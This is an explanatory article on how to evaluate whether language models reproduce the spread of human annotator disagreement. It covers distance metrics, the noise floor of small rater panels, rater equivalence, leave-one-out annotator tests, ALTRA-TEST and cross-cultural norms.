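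Manhattan distance and cross-entropy don't account for the order of answers on a scale. In one sarcasm item, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four raters scored the reply 1, 1, 2 and 3 out of 6. A model that predicts all 4s and a model that predicts all 6s both have a Manhattan distance of 2 from these ratings, since no rater chose either number. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, measures how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Turning the ratings into all 4s means moving half of them three steps, a quarter two steps and a quarter one step, for a distance of 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.25. The distance to all 6s is 4.25. LeWiDi used this measure for sarcasm and paraphrase, and Manhattan distance for irony and inference.

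A model can also predict each rater's answer. On yes-or-no items, the per-rater error is the share of raters whose label the model gets wrong. For rating scales, LeWiDi averaged the gaps between predicted and actual ratings and divided by the length of the scale. If a model predicted 1, 1, 2 and 2 for the four sarcasm ratings, it would be one step off for one of the four raters, and the error would be 0.25 / 5 = 0.05.

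A model can score well on distance and badly on per-rater error, or the reverse. Suppose two of four raters choose "entailment" and two choose "neutral". If the model swaps the two groups' labels, its predicted distribution is perfect but its per-rater error is 100%. Now suppose 60% of people say "yes" and the model has no way to tell which ones. Predicting "yes" for everyone gives the lowest possible per-rater error but a badly wrong distribution.

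A looser test checks only whether a model is less certain about the items that divide people. Plank lists a version based on entropy, which is zero when everybody agrees and highest when answers are spread evenly. Researchers calculate the entropy of people's answers and of the model's predictions for each item, then correlate the two across items. This can show whether a model could help flag contested posts, but it ignores which answer is favored. If 20% of people say "yes" to a yes/no question and the model predicts 80%, the two entropies are identical.

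Researchers haven't settled on one score. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) compared scores and training methods across several datasets and proposed new scores based on fuzzy set theory, in which an item can belong partly to a category. They generally got the best results by training on disaggregated or soft labels rather than directly on the new scores. A project that keeps each annotator's labels separate can therefore use a fairly simple training method, whichever score it later reports.

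### The floor set by few raters

Even a perfect model can't be expected to score a distance of zero against a small panel. Suppose the population splits 60:40 on a yes-or-no item and the model predicts exactly that. Five random raters can only produce shares of 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, and their split will often differ from 60:40.

| Number who say "yes" | Chance | Manhattan distance from 60:40 |
|---|---|---|
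| 0 | 1% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 35% | 0 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.8 |

The average distance, weighted by these chances, is 0.33. This is twice the mean absolute error of 0.17 given earlier for five raters, because Manhattan distance counts the gap once for "yes" and once for "no". A model that predicted 50:50 for such items would average 0.40, only 0.07 more than a model that predicted the true split. With 100 raters per item, the model that predicted the true split would average about 0.08.

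Like mean absolute error, Manhattan distance can give overconfident models better scores when panels are small. If 90% of people would say "yes", a model that predicts 90% has an average distance of 0.24 from the answers of five raters, while one that predicts 100% has an average distance of only 0.20. Cross-entropy doesn't have this fault, so LeWiDi's change of measure solved one problem but made overconfidence a worse one, at least on the irony dataset, which has about five labels per item.

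To measure how much two groups of people differ, Nie and colleagues recruited a second group of 100 people to label 200 items from each part of ChaosNLI and compared the two groups' distributions. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the groups was 0.06 and 0.07 on the two inference collections, while the best of nine language models scored 0.22 and 0.31. On the second collection, every model did slightly worse than assigning each label a probability of one third, which scored 0.30.

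Those models date from 2018 to 2020, and nobody had trained them to predict a spread of opinion. Accuracy was a poor guide to distance, which is the more durable result. On that second collection, the model with the best Jensen–Shannon distance had the second-lowest accuracy. Accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with most agreement to about 50% on those with least, so most of the remaining errors were on items where people also disagreed.

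### Getting a distribution from a language model

An image classifier produces a probability for every category, but a language model normally produces text. Researchers have three main ways to turn that text into a distribution.

One way to get a model's spread of answers is to read its token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt ends with "Answer yes or no:", researchers can look up the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and rescale them to add up to 1. This takes a single run, but many companies don't give outsiders these numbers. It also works badly for a model that reasons before it answers, because the reasoning usually arrives at one answer, which then gets a probability near 1.

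Repeated sampling, in which researchers ask the same question many times and count the answers, needs no special access to the model. The result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. If the token probabilities are 60% for "yes" and 40% for "no", about 60% of samples are "yes" at a temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5, and all of them at 0. None of these settings corresponds to anything about the human population, so none is obviously right. Sampling also adds chance error on the model's side. If researchers compare five raters with five samples, and both come from the same 60:40 split, the average Manhattan distance is still 0.48.

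The third way is to ask the model for percentages, for example "What share of raters would call this comment hateful?" A person can be certain that a hot dog isn't a sandwich and still know that many people think it is. Sampling that person's answers would suggest unanimity, because they would answer the same way every time, but they could estimate the split quite well if asked. Similarly, a model's uncertainty about its own answer can differ from its estimate of how people would answer.

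Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared sampling a model's answers repeatedly with asking it to estimate the percentages directly. They used 120 matched settings, on datasets of hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. The estimated percentages came closer to the human split in 92.5% of settings on randomly chosen items, and in 98.3% on items with strong disagreement. Sampling was better at finding the majority label, with the estimated percentages doing better only 28.3% of the time.

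Part of that gap comes from the instructions. In the sampling condition, Ni and colleagues asked for the most likely human label and drew ten answers. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would give the majority label all ten times and score badly against the spread of human answers. The experiment is a good reason to ask for percentages, but it is weaker evidence about what sampling would show if the model were asked for its own judgment.

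Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category and compared these probabilities with the votes of human raters. One dataset contains 3,575 news sentences, each with five human judgments of whether it is factual, opinion or mixed. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' probabilities and the human votes was between 0.13 and 0.16. It rose to between 0.26 and 0.30 when Wang and Li kept only each model's top category. On a hate speech dataset, all three models' probabilities were also closer to the human votes than their single labels were.

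Almost any hedging would bring a model closer to people who disagree, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the models' probabilities reflected how contested each sentence was. Wang and Li have better evidence for that. Among sentences that a model labelled "factual", those given a higher probability generally had a larger share of human votes for "factual". The same was true for "opinion", but there was no comparable pattern for "mixed", the category that most invites disagreement.

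### Results from LeWiDi 2025

Fifteen teams submitted predictions to LeWiDi 2025. The organisers compared them with a baseline that gives every item the same answer, the most frequent distribution or label in the training data. Lower scores are better throughout.

| Dataset | Distance: best system | Distance: baseline | Per-rater error: best system | Per-rater error: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
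| Sarcasm (Wasserstein) | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Irony (Manhattan) | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Paraphrase (Wasserstein) | 0.98 | 3.23 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Inference (Manhattan) | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

The Wasserstein figures depend on the length of the scale, which is five steps for sarcasm and ten for paraphrase. The best systems were off by about 15% of the scale for sarcasm and 10% for paraphrase.

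Systems did far better on the two datasets with four raters than on the two with hundreds. Each of the four raters labelled hundreds of items, which gives a model plenty of data for learning that person's habits. The leading systems for per-rater prediction on the four-rater datasets also used the raters' written explanations. Few datasets include these, so the low errors for paraphrase and inference are probably a poor guide to what a moderation team could expect.

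The irony result is harder to interpret. Only one team beat the baseline on per-rater error by a statistically significant margin. The best distance was 0.42, but the floor against five random raters is roughly 0.24 to 0.38 for items that split the population between 90:10 and 50:50. A system that knows the particular raters could in principle get below that floor, and unanimous items would lower it. Still, part of the 0.42 surely comes from the small panels rather than the models.

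The overall winner, Opt-ICL, was a large language model first trained on more than 40 other datasets with disagreement. To predict a rater's label, it was given as many of that rater's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. Its developers found that these labels greatly improved its predictions and that demographic details made almost no difference, which agrees with the earlier evidence that a rater's group is a weak guide to their individual answers. Another team found, however, that nationality and ethnicity helped a smaller model. A system built on BERT, a much smaller type of model from 2018, beat the large language models at per-rater prediction on the paraphrase and inference datasets.

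The top three systems predicted each rater's label and then added up the predictions to get a distribution. That worked because the systems had learned something about the individual raters. Every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge, so the competition didn't show whether any system can predict the labels of people who weren't in its training data. A comparison with a reference population depends on that ability, because the population is always larger than the rater pool.

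### Reasoning models and contested items

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. Much of this training uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and rewards the model when its final answer is right. Ni and colleagues suspected that this training might prepare models poorly for questions with several defensible answers.

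They compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, released in early 2025, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. They tested the chat models with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. For each of five sets of labels, they assembled 200 items on which between a third and a half of the raters held the minority view. The figures below are the average gaps between the predicted and actual share of "yes" answers on these items, with no worked examples in the prompt.

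| Labels | Chat model, no reasoning | Chat model, step by step | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Hate speech | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Positive emotion | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Negative emotion | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Across all the matched settings, the reasoning models came closer to people on these divided items only 18% of the time. On randomly chosen items, where people mostly agree more, the results were mixed. Longer reasoning rarely helped.

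Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because chat models usually did better when told to reason. Ni and colleagues read the models' reasoning on 40 items where DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart gave different predictions. For 85% of them, the reasoning model's text focused on the labelling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the chat model's text covered how people from different backgrounds might react. This fits the idea that training on checkable answers pushes a model towards a single correct answer, though 40 items is a small sample and newer reasoning models may behave differently.

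At least a third of the raters were in the minority on every high-disagreement item, so a model that always predicted 50% would never be off by more than 0.17. All fifteen averages in the table are worse. These items mainly test whether a model will predict disagreement at all, and most of these models predicted too little of it. They don't test whether a model can pick out the contested items from a normal mixture, where always predicting 50% would do very badly.

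Small models trained on thousands of human labels did better than the large language models on most test sets. Scale helped less with disagreement than with majority labels, and it helped even less on the items people disagreed on most.

### Emotions and TikTok posts

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, used sampling on a much finer-grained task. They took 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people had each labelled, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Four small language models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B) then labelled every comment 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures.

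The models' distributions were far from people's, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence between 0.45 and 0.59. RoBERTa, a small older model trained on labels from the same dataset, scored 0.30. Higher temperatures brought every language model closer but did not close the gap. For GPT-5.4-mini, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the divergence only from 0.575 to 0.554.

With so few raters and 28 categories, the floor must be high, but it can't be measured without a second panel of people. Comparing only the comments where all the raters chose the same emotion largely avoids this problem. On those comments, the language models still had divergences of 0.31 to 0.56, while RoBERTa's was 0.10. Much of the gap therefore comes from the models choosing different emotions from people even when people agree. Three of the four used "disapproval" and "annoyance" too often and "neutral" too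 rarely. Corrections based on a sample of human labels reduced the divergence by up to 14%.

The models were also poor at identifying which comments people disagree about. The correlation between human and model entropy was between 0.20 and 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa. The models did best on emotions that people tend to name outright, such as gratitude and love, and worst on ones that a reader has to infer, such as approval and realization. A researcher could reasonably use such a model in place of raters to count thank-you messages, but not to study mild approval.

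Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested models that can process video as well as text on 300 TikTok posts about the 2024 state election in Saxony, all of which the platform had removed. Raters answered five questions about each post, and the researchers grouped the questions by whether agreement reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.667. Raters agreed well on whether a post was political or concerned Saxony, and less well on whether it was intolerant, entertaining or thought-provoking. For the questions with less agreement, the researchers ran each model five times and compared its share of "yes" answers with the raters' share, using Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the two shares.

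On the question about intolerance, the medium-sized version of Google's Gemma 3 had a Brier score of 0.17 and the largest version 0.31. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL showed the same pattern, with 0.12 for the medium model and 0.20 for the largest. On the other two divided questions, though, the largest Qwen model was the best of its family. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't determine how well a model reflects disagreement. That conclusion is fair, but three questions about 300 posts can't establish that medium-sized models are generally better.

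They suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them more confident, so that repeated runs vary too little. This would matter less if researchers asked models to estimate what percentage of people would give each answer. Neither the TikTok study nor the emotion study did this. Both are good evidence against treating repeated runs of one model as a panel of raters, but weaker evidence about how well models can estimate human disagreement.

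### When a model plays a member of a group

Some researchers try to restore the missing variety by telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a young woman or a blind man. Averages can make this look more successful than it is. Suppose half of a group answers 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 5. A model that always answers 3 when told to play a member of this group gets the average right, although nobody in the group would say 3. The mismatch does show up in the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the group's, which is 2, half of the maximum.

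In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four language models with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities. The models tended to flatten groups, giving less varied answers than the groups' real members did. They also misportrayed some groups, answering more like outsiders imagining a member's views than like the members themselves. Changing the prompts and settings reduced both problems but didn't remove them.

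Flattening and misportrayal need different checks. Comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread within a group can reveal flattening, even when the model's average is right. This comparison can miss misportrayal, because a model could reproduce the full variety of outsiders' ideas about the group. To detect misportrayal, researchers have to collect answers from members and from outsiders imitating them, and see which the model resembles more. Most soft-label datasets don't include answers from outsiders imitating a group.

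## Setting a fair human yardstick

A model that agrees with people on 60% of items may be doing badly, or it may be doing as well as any model could. To tell which, researchers need to know how people score on the same test. Suppose 60% of people answer A to an item, 30% answer B and 10% answer C. Two people chosen at random both answer A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, both answer B with probability 0.09 and both answer C with probability 0.01, so they agree 46% of the time. A model that always answers A agrees with a random person 60% of the time. It scores higher than people do, but it doesn't resemble this population, because 40% of people answer B or C.

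### Agreement between people

Researchers often treat the rate at which people agree with each other as the highest score a model can reach. That is a mistake, as the example shows. If pₖ is the share of people who give answer k, then

agreement between two random people = Σ pₖ²

best possible agreement with a random person = the largest pₖ

The first figure can't exceed the second, because the first is a weighted average of the shares and the second is the largest share. The two are equal only when everyone agrees or when people split evenly among the answers they give. On the item above, a model that scores below 46% agrees with people less than an ordinary person does. One that scores between 46% and 60% gives popular answers more often than an ordinary person does. No single answer can score above 60%. Neither figure limits how accurate a model can be on a question with a correct answer,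 since most raters may be wrong.

The model and the people also have to face the same opponents. Resnick and colleagues warn against comparing a model's agreement with the majority vote to one person's agreement with another person. Suppose 60% of people would say "yes" to every item and the model always says "yes":

| Scored against | Model | Random person |
|---|---|---|
| One other person | 60% | 52% |
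| The majority of 11 other people | 75% | 55% |

Each row is a like-for-like comparison, although the second has the majority-vote bias described earlier. Taking the model's score from the second row and the person's from the first would increase a lead of 8 points to 23.

A different error, scoring raters against a majority that includes their own votes, favours people. If three raters answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each matches the majority 75% of the time. A model that also tossed a coin would match it only 50% of the time and would look much worse than the raters. Researchers should therefore exclude each rater from the panel used to score that rater.

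### Predicting the average is not resembling a person

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most striking results in favour of models. The study combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). GPT-4.5 then estimated the average rating of each scenario.

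GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and every one of the 555 participants was further from the group averages. Three later models also did better than nearly everyone:

| Model | Average error | Participants it beat | Participants it beat with whole numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
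| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column matters because participants could only give whole numbers, while the models could answer 6.43. Rounding the models' estimates made little difference.

But the models predicted the group's average, while the participants gave their own ratings. If half of a group rates a behaviour 3 and the other half 7, a model that predicts 5 beats every member, because each member's rating is 2 points from the average.

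Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but defend the comparison. They argue that people who rate how appropriate a behaviour is mostly report a norm they think others share, so each rating is also an estimate of the group's view. This is plausible for shouting in church, where hardly anyone would confuse the norm with a personal taste, but less convincing for behaviours that divide people. A participant who finds kissing at the movies rude but knows that most people tolerate it had no instruction to report the majority's view. The researchers suggest giving people the prediction task too, which would settle the matter.

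Even if every rating were an estimate of the norm, one person would be a low standard for comparison, because averaging several people's ratings cancels much of their individual error. Judging by the study's figures, ratings of a typical scenario have a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average of about six randomly chosen people would come as close to the group's average as GPT-4.5 did. Matching six people's average is still impressive for a model, but it is a more modest claim than doing better than all 555 individuals.

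The models also tended to make similar mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, while people rated it 6.4, perhaps because people thought of hymn books. Two of the three later models also rated it too low. Across all scenarios, the correlations between different models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Averaging several models would therefore remove less error than averaging people whose errors are independent.

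The result supports a performance claim about predicting average American norms, but not a likeness claim. It also doesn't extend to other countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) found that four models underestimated the differences between 90 societies by more than half.

### The disagreement deconvolution

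Slips and real differences of opinion both limit the best score a model can get against individual people. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduces a way to remove the slips and measure the remaining disagreement. It defines a person's primary label as the one they would give most often if they judged the same item many times. The method estimates how often people depart from their primary labels and what those labels probably were, then compares the model with each person's primary label instead of a gold label.

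Gordon and colleagues estimate how often people depart from their primary labels by using questions that the same worker answered more than once. Many projects repeat some questions to catch inattentive workers. For datasets without repeats, the researchers approximate the rate from patterns in the table of items and raters.

A simplified example shows the arithmetic. Suppose people contradict themselves 18% of the time when they answer a yes-or-no question twice. If each answer has the same chance f of being a slip, a contradiction happens when exactly one of the two answers is a slip, so 2f(1 − f) = 0.18 and f = 0.1. Now suppose 30% of the labels for a comment are "toxic". Those labels come from people who think so and didn't slip, plus people who don't think so and did:

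0.30 = p × 0.9 + (1 − p) × 0.1

This gives p = 0.25. A model that answers "not toxic" therefore agrees with the considered view of 75% of people, rather than the 70% in the raw labels. If only 10% of the labels had been "toxic", slips alone could explain all of them.

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to several well-known tasks. They measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one; guessing scores 0.5. On a popular dataset of toxic comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, models had reached 0.95 against the combined labels. A hypothetical classifier that matched every combined label would score 1 against those labels but only 0.73 against people's primary labels.

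The paper's abstract presents this as a correction from 0.95 to 0.73, but 0.73 is the imaginary classifier's score, and the real models presumably score lower. The adjustment made little difference on object recognition, where people mostly agree, so the method does not automatically produce a gap as large as the one on toxicity. The toxicity gap also remains after the method tries to remove raters' slips, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of it.

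In one of the paper's examples, a high agreement figure conceals this problem. The reported agreement between raters on about 24,000 tweets was 92%, but a majority labeled only 5% of the tweets as hate speech, and raters did so unanimously for only 1.3%. Almost all the agreement was about tweets that nobody would want to remove. A classifier that never labeled a tweet as hate speech would match the majority on 95% of them.

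Scoring the spread of answers, as in the previous section, doesn't replace this kind of test. A model could predict that people split 60 to 40 over a comment and get a perfect score on any distance measure. The website would still have to keep the comment or delete it, and at least 40% of people would object. Gordon and colleagues suggest calculating the best possible score before collecting a full dataset, so that a team can redesign the task or plan for contested cases.

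Like any check based on repeated questions, the method does not detect a misreading that a person makes every time, and counts it as an opinion.

### How many people is a model worth?

To judge whether a model would do better than the current human process, a manager needs more than the best possible score. Rater equivalence, the smallest number of people whose combined judgment scores better than the model's, is a more direct measure. Resnick and colleagues find it with a power curve, which shows how the score of a panel of people rises as the panel grows.

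They set aside one rater's labels as the reference for scoring. They then draw a panel of a given size from the other labels, combine its labels into one answer per item, and score that answer against the reference. They repeat this with up to 200 different divisions of the raters and average the results, then do the same for other panel sizes. They score the model against the same held-out raters, so the comparison is fair.

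Suppose 80% of people give the same answer to each item, with "yes" the popular answer on half the items and "no" on the rest. If panels vote, the power curve looks like this:

| People on the panel | Agreement with a held-out rater |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 7 | 78% |
| Very many | 80% |

A model that scores 75% has a rater equivalence between four and five. The curve flattens quickly, so small errors in a good model's score can change its rater equivalence a lot. A model that always gives the popular answer scores 80%, and no finite panel beats it, so its rater equivalence is infinite even though it never expresses the minority view. A high rater equivalence is therefore evidence that a model carries as much information as several people, but not that it behaves like any of them.

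In one case study, Resnick and colleagues examined an early Jigsaw classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia. They used a random sample of 2,000 comments from a set of 23,179, each judged by 10 to 20 people. The classifier's rater equivalence was 4.24. This rose to 7.63 after they adjusted the classifier's probabilities so that, for example, when it gave comments a 40% chance of being attacks, people called about 40% of them attacks. The margin of error was wide because the score lay on the flat part of the curve.

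The classifier's developers had reported that it beat groups of three people but not five. They had scored it against the majority vote of ten raters, and their sample contained extra comments from users Wikipedia had blocked. The same classifier can therefore be worth fewer than five people in one test and more than seven in another. Together with the toxicity result, this also suggests that a model can be worth several raters even on a task where many people would reject its answers, because people also disagree with each other's answers.

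The panel needs a good method of combining its labels, or the model will look better than it is. Resnick and colleagues use a method that learns from other items. If 90% of the other items with two "yes" labels and one "no" received "yes" as their next label, it predicts a 90% chance of "yes" for a new item with the same pattern. In their study of images on Reddit, the site's votes were equivalent to 2.39 people when the panel used this method, but seemed equivalent to 11.41 when it used the share of its members who preferred each image. The second method is overconfident because after one label it predicts that everyone else will agree.

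A model can also perform worse than a single human rater. A classifier that rated the credibility of news events had a rater equivalence of 0.48, which means a team could have done as well by asking one person about 48% of the events and using the overall average for the rest.

### Leaving out one rater at a time

Many researchers only want to know whether they can justify replacing a human rater with an LLM judge. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for deciding this that needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items.

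The researchers leave out one rater. For each item, they calculate the share of the remaining raters who agree with the model and the share who agree with the rater they left out. Whichever has the higher share gets a point, and both get one if they tie. The researchers then use a statistical test to check whether the model's share of points is higher than the rater's minus a margin. The margin reflects how much cheaper the model is, and is usually 0.10 for online workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.20 for experts.

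Suppose that, out of 100 items, the model agrees with more of the other raters than rater 1 does on 22, with fewer on 18, and with the same number on 60. If a tie gives each a point, the model scores 82 and rater 1 scores 78. With no margin, this lead could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.26). With a margin of 0.10, the test only has to show that the model isn't much worse than rater 1, and the model wins the comparison (p ≈ 0.015).

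The researchers repeat this for every rater and correct for having run several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters. To compare models, Calderon and colleagues recommend averaging each model's share of points over all raters. Because ties count in the model's favour, a reader could easily think it is further ahead of the raters than it is. In the example, the model has an 82% chance of being "as good as or better than" rater 1, but rater 1 also has a 78% chance of being as good as or better than the model.

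On nine of the ten datasets tested, at least one of six language models passed with one or more of the prompts. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now old, so this result is a poor guide to current models.

The test compares the model with particular people, so each of them must have labelled enough of the same items. Many datasets don't meet this requirement because hundreds of workers each labelled only a few items, or because the makers didn't record who gave which label.

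### Swapping a model into a panel

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, introduced a version that doesn't need to know who the raters were. It measures what happens to inter-rater agreement when a model replaces one member of a panel:

1. Draw a random set of items, allowing repeats.
2. For each item, draw three human labels and calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these all-human panels.
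3. Replace one randomly chosen label per item with the model's label and calculate alpha again.
4. Subtract the first alpha from the second and add a margin.
5. Repeat this 300 times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

The default margin is 10% of the raters' disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha). The allowed fall is therefore larger for tasks on which people disagree more:

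| Human alpha | Allowed fall | Mixed panels must stay above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | −0.045 |

Omar and colleagues chose this margin using simulated raters, whose accuracy they could control. With 200 items, models more accurate than the raters passed 98% of the time, and less accurate models passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the more accurate models still passed 88% of the time.

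They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Some models cannot handle every medium, so there were 201 pairs of model and dataset. With the default prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 pairs passed (35%). The best single prompting method, a vote over three prompts, produced 83 passes. When each model used whichever of up to five methods worked best for it, 95 pairs passed (47%). That last figure is probably slightly too high, because several attempts on the same items give a model more chances to pass by luck.

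Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. With the default prompt, every model passed at inferring star ratings from restaurant reviews, and none passed on four datasets, including those on persuasiveness and loneliness. High human agreement doesn't mean that a model will do well. On loneliness, human alpha was 0.90, the highest of any dataset, and the best model lowered it to 0.61.

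One dataset, CIFAR-10H, allowed a check against correct answers because its photographs have original labels as well as the crowd's. An average person matches the original label 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works for questions with correct answers, but it can't show what a pass means when people legitimately disagree.

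### What a pass shows

A pass is evidence that the model preserves whatever the raters have in common. In 49 of the 71 default passes, swapping in the model increased agreement. That is useful for anyone who needs one label per item, but it doesn't make the model a typical person. On the item from the start of this section, a panel of three people has an average agreement between pairs of 46%. If a model that always answers A replaces one of them, two of the three pairs agree 60% of the time, and the average rises to 55% because the model has removed some of the panel's disagreement.

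The test also favours models that follow the larger of two groups with different views. Omar and colleagues simulated pools of ten raters, with splits ranging from nine against one to five against five, in which each group had its own correct answer to every item. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, even when it was somewhat less reliable than the human raters. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even when it was more reliable. With nine raters against one, only 30% of panels of three include the tenth person, so ignoring that person's views has little effect on a model's result.

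When people hardly agree at all, a useless model can pass. If a model's labels are random but have the same overall frequencies as people's, replacing one label in three removes two thirds of the panel's agreement above chance. For a human alpha of 0.05, that is a fall of only 0.03, well within the margin of 0.095. The fall equals the margin when alpha is about 0.13, and the simulations fit this calculation once allowance is made for chance:

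| Human alpha | How often a random model passed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | Never |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 6% to 12% |
| Below 0.05 | 62% to 92% |

Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Five of their own datasets, all about preferences or the quality of speech, fall below that level. These datasets account for 39 of the 201 pairs, so readers should not treat the overall pass rate as the rate at which models can usefully replace people.

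Finally, like any comparison with human labels, the test can't detect mistakes that a model shares with the raters. A model that made exactly the raters' mistakes would agree with them as well as any rater does. In a simulation where people and models were drawn towards the same wrong answers, the test still rejected 98% of the models that were less accurate than the raters, but it could detect those models because they made more errors than people did.

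### Testing for variation and for each group

Omar and colleagues offer two variants for studies in which disagreement matters. In one, the equivalence variant, a model fails if it raises or lowers agreement by more than the margin. The model that always answers A should fail because it makes the panel too uniform.

This stricter test needs far more data. With a slightly wider margin of 12.5%, simulated models that were exactly as reliable as the raters passed only 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a model differs from people.

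Passing doesn't show that a model answers as people do, either. Suppose 60% of people choose one answer to each item, 30% choose a second and 10% choose a third, while a model gives the most popular answer 72% of the time and the least popular 28% of the time. The model agrees with a random person on 0.72 × 60% + 0.28 × 10% = 46% of items, exactly as often as people agree with each other. Yet it gives the least popular answer almost three times as often as people do and never gives the second most popular one. Comparing the spread of answers would reveal the difference. Omar and colleagues used only one answer per item from each model and left a test of the full spread to future work.

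The group-wise variant runs the ordinary test separately within each group of raters. It needs at least three labels per item from every group, which few datasets have. Omar and colleagues used DICES, the chatbot safety dataset in which all 123 raters judged every conversation, and formed 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed against the whole pool when each used its best prompt. They were two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. Only Gemma, a small open model, passed in all 13 groups as well. Gemini and Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx raters, and Luna failed in that group and two others.

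Omar and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that the group-wise test exposed a misalignment that the pooled test had averaged out. All the failures were narrow, and failing this kind of test means only that the researchers couldn't rule out an unacceptable loss of agreement. Also, if a suitable model had a 90% chance of passing each of the 13 tests and the tests were independent, it would pass all of them only about 25% of the time.

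The small groups are also a problem. The test resamples conversations and labels but not the raters themselves, so it doesn't measure how much the result depends on these particular 22 Latinx raters. The multi-level bootstrap that Pandita and colleagues applied to the same dataset does resample raters, and combining it with the group-wise test would better indicate whether the failures would recur with other raters from the same group.

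## Comparing a model with people in different cultures

A model that agrees with raters in one country may disagree with people elsewhere, and most published findings about "human" behaviour come from only a few countries. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan introduced the label WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) in 2010 to criticise psychology's reliance on such limited samples. They argued that people in WEIRD societies are a narrow and unusual sample, often at one end of the human range. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes them as more individualistic, more trusting of strangers and less respectful of authority than most of humanity. Populations differ even in how they respond to visual illusions.

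### Offers in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it, and if they reject it, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. In the usual laboratory samples, people offer about 40% on average and reject about one offer in six.

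Henrich and another group of colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and published the combined results in 2005. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to more than half. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who cooperate mostly within the family, made some of the lowest offers. Someone who had seen only the laboratory results could easily have assumed, wrongly, that an offer of 40% was typical of people everywhere.

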